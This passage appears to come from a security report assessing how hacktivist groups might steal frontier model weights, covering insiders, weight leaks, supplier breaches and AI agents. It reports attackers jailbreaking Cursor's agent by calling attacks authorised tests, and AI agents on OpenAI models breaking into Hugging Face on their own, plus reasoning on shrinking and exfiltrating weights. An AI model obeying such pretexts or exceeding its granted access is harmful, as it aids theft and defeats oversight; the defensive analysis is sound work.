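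How much a missing security measure matters depends on which one it is. SL3 includes regular searches of the premises for planted devices, and skipping them would not make a company an easier target for a group working from another continent. A forgotten copy of the weights could. Nevo and colleagues warn that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, and they give a less secure copy as an example. They also consider five settings in which a company has to protect its weights, from training to a customer's own premises, so a forgotten copy could be in any of several places.

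In the chain above, an OC3 operation had about a 6% chance of success when the company tracked copies of the weights well enough to cut the chance of the last step succeeding to 10%. If the company lost track of one copy and the last step returned to 50%, the overall chance would rise fivefold to 31.5%, even though the attackers had gained no skill, money or time. A rating of "just below SL3" applies in both cases. A planner who wants to know how close a capable hacktivist group is to stealing the weights therefore needs the list of missing security measures more than the rating.

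## What could lift a hacktivist operation to a higher tier

A hacktivist group can move up RAND's scale without getting better at hacking, for example by gaining a government sponsor. A group without a sponsor might find an ally inside the company, get in through a supplier that someone else has already breached, or hand much of the work to AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision).

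### A sympathiser on the staff

RAND places insiders with significant access in OC3, however little hacking skill they have. One sympathetic employee can therefore raise an amateur group from OC1 to OC3. The employee is already logged in, probably knows where the weights are and may have a legitimate reason to open them. An outsider would need weeks to get that far.

The odds of finding such an ally depend heavily on how many people have access. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal for a cause, which is only a guess. The chance that at least one person with access to the weights would do it is then 3% if 30 people have access and 26% if 300 do. The real odds are lower, because the group and the sympathiser still have to find each other, and under two-person approval the sympathiser may also have to fool a colleague.

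Insiders more often steal for money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Peter Williams sold parts of his employer's secret hacking tools to a Russian broker. The court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, which is more than the budget of an OC3 operation. Williams was a senior manager, and he got the tools out even though his employer presumably took secrecy seriously.

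Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, as amended in May 2025, requires defences against "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request it for a limited time. The terms are misleading because the definitions don't consider skill, so an unskilled engineer who can request access counts as sophisticated.

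Under the standard, Anthropic therefore promises to stop hacktivists and many employees, but not the employees who would be most useful to hacktivists. The standard doesn't specify whether the promise holds when hacktivists and these employees work together. Anthropic explains why it excluded state programmes but not why it excluded these insiders, though it commits to improving protections as it prepares for higher security levels. It probably excluded them because they are very hard to stop. When Anthropic removes someone's right to request access, that person moves from the excluded group to the covered one, so shortening the access list also broadens the promise.

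Anthropic's summary of the standard also puts "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors" out of scope, which is looser wording than the standard uses. Kaspersky moved Head Mare into that class in 2026. Read literally, the summary would mean that Anthropic's promise no longer covers a hacktivist group once the group reaches APT level.

### Weights that left with permission

In two well-known cases, model weights leaked after the developer had shared them with outsiders. In February 2023, Meta offered its Llama models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, an anonymous user posted a download link on the forum 4chan. That person had presumably been approved for access or got the files from someone who had. In January 2024, a model made by the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee"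 of a customer with early access had leaked it.

The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's model weights did not require anyone to break into either company. Neither leak was clearly activism, but some people believe on principle that model weights should be free, and an employee who held that view would have a political motive. The cases are a weaker guide to closed frontier models, because Meta and Mistral had sent copies to outsiders. Meta could not monitor computers in other organizations' laboratories, whereas a developer that keeps the weights on machines it controls can watch what its staff do with them.

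The Mistral copy was also quantised, meaning that its numbers were stored less precisely, which made the file smaller. Going from 16 bits per number to four would shrink a one-terabyte model to 250 gigabytes. At one megabit per second, the slowest connection considered in the previous section, the smaller file would take 23 days to copy instead of 93. On the same assumption about discovery, the chance of finishing unnoticed would rise from 1% to 32%. However, a quantised model is usually somewhat worse, and making one requires access to the weights. Companies may also already store their models in a compact form, in which case quantising would shrink them less. Still, a company that limits its outgoing data should base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing.

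Mensch added that the leaked copy had a watermark, which could help Mistral work out whose copy it was. That might deter an employee who wants to keep his job, but it would do less to deter an activist who expects to be caught and thinks the leak is worth it.

### Fireworks and the keys it held

The criminals who breached Fireworks in October 2026 were not hacktivists, but a hacktivist group could use the same kind of route. Greig's list of the losses did not include weights, although Fireworks' own update did, stating that the early October breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts (quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, calls the last item incomplete model weights. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, uses a Chinese word that means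 unfinished, which suggests the models were still in training.

So the intruders reached some weights, but it is less clear whether they kept a copy. Fireworks linked the attack to a group that resells stolen access to AI models, and such a group might have no use for a half-trained model. Nothing suggests that the weights belonged to a frontier model. Fireworks runs open models, whose original weights anyone can download, so the customers probably stood to lose only their own private changes.

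In its first notice, on October 9, Fireworks reported no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models. The correction came a month later, after outside investigators had looked. A company that gives an early assurance that its weights are safe may not have finished checking.

The second breach, through a cloud supplier, was short. According to 杨, Fireworks detected it on October 24, the day the intruder got in. But it involved tens of thousands of files, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal carried.

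Intruders then reached Fireworks' customers through keys those customers had given it. David reports that an intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read Uber drivers' licence data without triggering Uber's alerts. At the coding company Cursor, a key issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from coding agents. Those records contained more credentials, which led to a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Cursor's servers delivered the extension for about 11 hours. David notes that the public statements don't confirm that a single intrusion caused all of this, but each company traces its own incident to Fireworks.

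RAND scores attacking a company through a supplier as mainly a method for OC3 attackers, but it gives even amateurs a fair chance of using exposed credentials. If a capable group breaks into a supplier and leaves credentials exposed, a much less capable group may be able to use them.

A hacktivist group with a few thousand dollars could plausibly also buy access. Greig reports that Google's investigators found some criminals now specialise in breaking in, then hand over to others who resell the access. But what they sell is the use of models, not access to stored weights.

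Anthropic requires the companies that host its models to have security controls equivalent to its own, including protections against insiders and approval for access. This is sensible for copies of the weights that Anthropic knows about, but it does less to protect against a forgotten key in a smaller supplier's records, which is roughly how the damage spread from Fireworks to Cursor.

### NullBulge's poisoned AI tools

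Free software is also part of the supply chain. In 2024 a group called NullBulge began spreading malicious AI tools while claiming to act against AI. According to Security Boulevard's *California Man Will Plead Guilty to Last Year’s Disney Hack* (2025), the group said it was "protecting artists around the world", and reports at the time described it as Russian. At least one security company thought the activism was a cover for ordinary crime, including ransomware. 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* reports that the tools NullBulge compromised included ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images.

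According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*, Ryan Mitchell Kramer, a 25-year-old in Santa Clarita, California, posted a program that supposedly made AI art but gave him access to the computers of people who installed it. One of them worked for Disney and kept work passwords on a personal computer. In May 2024, Kramer used that person's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, to download about 1.1 terabytes of company data. In July, he threatened the employee while posing as a member of what prosecutors call a "fake Russia-based hacktivist group". When the employee didn't reply, he published everything. A judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison in May 2026, according to Hoodline's *Santa Clarita Man Sentenced For Disney Slack Hack* (2026).

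The Disney theft was apparently the work of one man, though an analyst who believed the name he used would have attributed it to a foreign group with a cause. The operation probably belongs in OC2, because he spent most of the months between the program's release and the theft waiting, and nothing in the prosecutors' account required much money.

Kramer still took more than a terabyte, which is at the bottom of RAND's range for the size of a frontier model's weights. But Slack is built to give employees files, so one employee's account was enough. A sensible company would not store its weights where a single employee's account could download them.

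Getting in through an employee's personal computer is more worrying for an AI company, because its staff are likely to try new AI programs at home. Hardware keys help more than a list of approved programs, which protects company laptops but not personal computers.

### What agents did in 2026

In 2024, RAND could measure an attack in people, months and dollars because skilled work still needed skilled people. Criminals have since begun to use AI agents for some of that work. The security company Gambit Security found that agents had breached 27 companies and stolen 600,000 credit card records (Ahmed, 2026, *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records*). In another case, the Russian-speaking operators of the Aurora ransomware used Cursor's agent against seven companies, getting past its safety restrictions by presenting the attacks as authorised tests (IBTimes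 UK, 2026, *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'*).

The Aurora operators brought in the agent after they had access to the victims' networks. In January 2024, the NCSC expected AI to give unskilled attackers no help at that stage. These attackers were not unskilled, so the case doesn't refute the forecast. Investigators documented 28 sessions in April and May, or four per victim, which looks more like a person consulting an assistant than an agent working alone.

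An incident that involved no criminals better shows how much work AI agents can do without staff. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and moved through its internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, of which Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000.

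At one minute each, those 17,000 actions would take a person about 283 hours, or nearly two person-months. At five minutes each, they would take about nine person-months. Both estimates exceed the one person-month at the top of OC2. They are probably too high, because an experienced intruder would have skipped many of the steps, but even a fraction of that work is far more than one person could do in a weekend.

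### The NCSC's forecast to 2027

In May 2025, before any of these cases, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted more modest changes. The NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, which means a chance of roughly 25% to 35% on the British government's probability scale. That estimate now looks too low, because the Hugging Face agents got in, gained more privileges and moved through the network by themselves. But the NCSC did warn that "technical surprise is likely", and one of the models behind the agents was unreleased, so no hacktivist could have used it at the time.

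The forecast groups hacktivists with novice criminals and hackers for hire. It predicts that skilled criminals will sell AI hacking tools as a service, which would help these groups, "from a low base", to gather information opportunistically and cause disruption. Only skilled attackers who can adapt models or build their own are forecast to get better at finding zero-days. On this view, a typical DDoS group would improve at what it already does but get no closer to stealing model weights. The Cyber Partisans, who have programmers, might gain much more.

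Hacktivists' own use of AI is harder to judge. One borderline case is FunkSec, a ransomware group that appeared in late 2024. The security company Check Point reported in January 2025 that the group's members seemed inexperienced, that some had a background in hacktivism and that they had probably written their malware with AI's help. FunkSec claimed more than 85 victims in a month, but some of the data it published came from old hacktivist leaks, so AI may have improved its reputation more than its ability.

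### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders get the same tools, which may offset some of what attackers gain from them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), after the July break-in the company ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers to analyse the attack, so that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company. Anthropic was already using Claude in 2025 to help review routine changes to its code.

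The argument that AI also helps defenders is most convincing for frontier companies. They have the strongest models months before anyone else and can use them to search for flaws in their own systems first. A hacktivist group has to use either a public model, which its developer monitors, or an open one, which will often be weaker.

The argument is much less convincing for everyone those companies depend on. The NCSC expects a "digital divide" between systems that keep up with AI-assisted attacks and a large number that don't, and sees only a remote chance that every defender will have AI tools by 2027. It also says attackers now begin exploiting newly published flaws within days, and it expects AI to shorten that time further. A large AI company can probably install a fix that fast, but a small contractor with access to its systems, like the one through which intruders got into Aeroflot,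 may not.

AI agents and poorly secured suppliers pose a greater risk together than separately. Cheap agents let a small group check hundreds of suppliers for one that is behind on its updates, a task that used to be too tedious for volunteers. The AI company's own tools, even if excellent, help little when the mistake is on a supplier's computer.

### Counting work instead of people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept RAND's numbers in 2026, so an OC2 operation is still one person with several weeks and a $10,000 budget. The table shows how much agent labour that person could buy with the whole budget. The hourly costs are illustrative, and a month means 160 working hours.

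| Cost of agent work equal to one skilled hour | Hours bought with $10,000 | Total labour, with the attacker's own month | Category by labour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | 1.6 person-months | Just above OC2 |
| $10 | 1,000 | 7 person-months | OC3 |
| $1 | 10,000 | 64 person-months | Above the OC3 limit of 40 |

The attacker might not even have to pay, because criminals can hijack a company's access to AI models and leave the company with the bill. Greig reports that these charges can pass $100,000 in a single day. At $10 an hour, that would buy more than 60 person-months of work.

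These totals overstate the attacker's capability, though. Sixty person-months of work by copies of one agent is worth less than the work of ten experts with different backgrounds, because every copy is likely to miss the same things. Agents also can't help much with methods that need a person on site or a large bribe. Of the eleven attack methods whose scores rise most between OC2 and OC3, five involve bribery, extortion or physical access. The other six involve software, suppliers and ordinary intrusion, and agents could plausibly help with all of them. A lone attacker with agents might therefore close about half of the gap between OC2 and OC3. An insider could provide some of the rest, such as physical access, so agents and an insider together are more dangerous than either alone.

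Speed has mixed effects. Under the earlier assumption about discovery, an intruder has a 5% chance of staying unnoticed for 60 days and a 91% chance for two days. If agents can do two months' work in a weekend, that would be a large advantage as long as the daily risk of discovery stayed the same. The daily risk would rise, though, because 17,000 actions are much easier to notice in a weekend than over two months. Agents also can't send data out faster than the limit on an outgoing connection allows.

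RAND's definitions don't need to change to account for AI agents, because they compare capability, and one person with good agents may be comparable to ten professionals. But people reading the table will go by the number of operators, so a planner who sees one activist with a small budget will write down OC2.

Defining the categories by the work an attacker can do requires a fixed date for the comparison or regular updates, because the ten professionals can use agents too. If the scale compares attackers with each other, a syndicate stays at OC3 and a lone activist at OC2, but both can do more each year, so an SL3 defence that was adequate in 2024 gradually becomes inadequate while the labels stay the same. If the scale is fixed to what ten professionals could do in 2024, the defence levels keep their meaning and attackers move up as they become more capable. The fixed scale seems better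 for a company deciding what to build, but someone has to keep re-rating the attackers.

Outsiders rarely see how much work went into an attack, so a definition based on work would be hard to apply to real groups. A company could still apply it to its own systems. It could give one competent tester a month and $10,000 worth of agents, give ten professionals without agents the several months that OC3 allows, and compare how close each gets to the weights. If the lone tester gets about as far as the team, then a lone activist with similar skill and agents is an OC3 attacker against that company.
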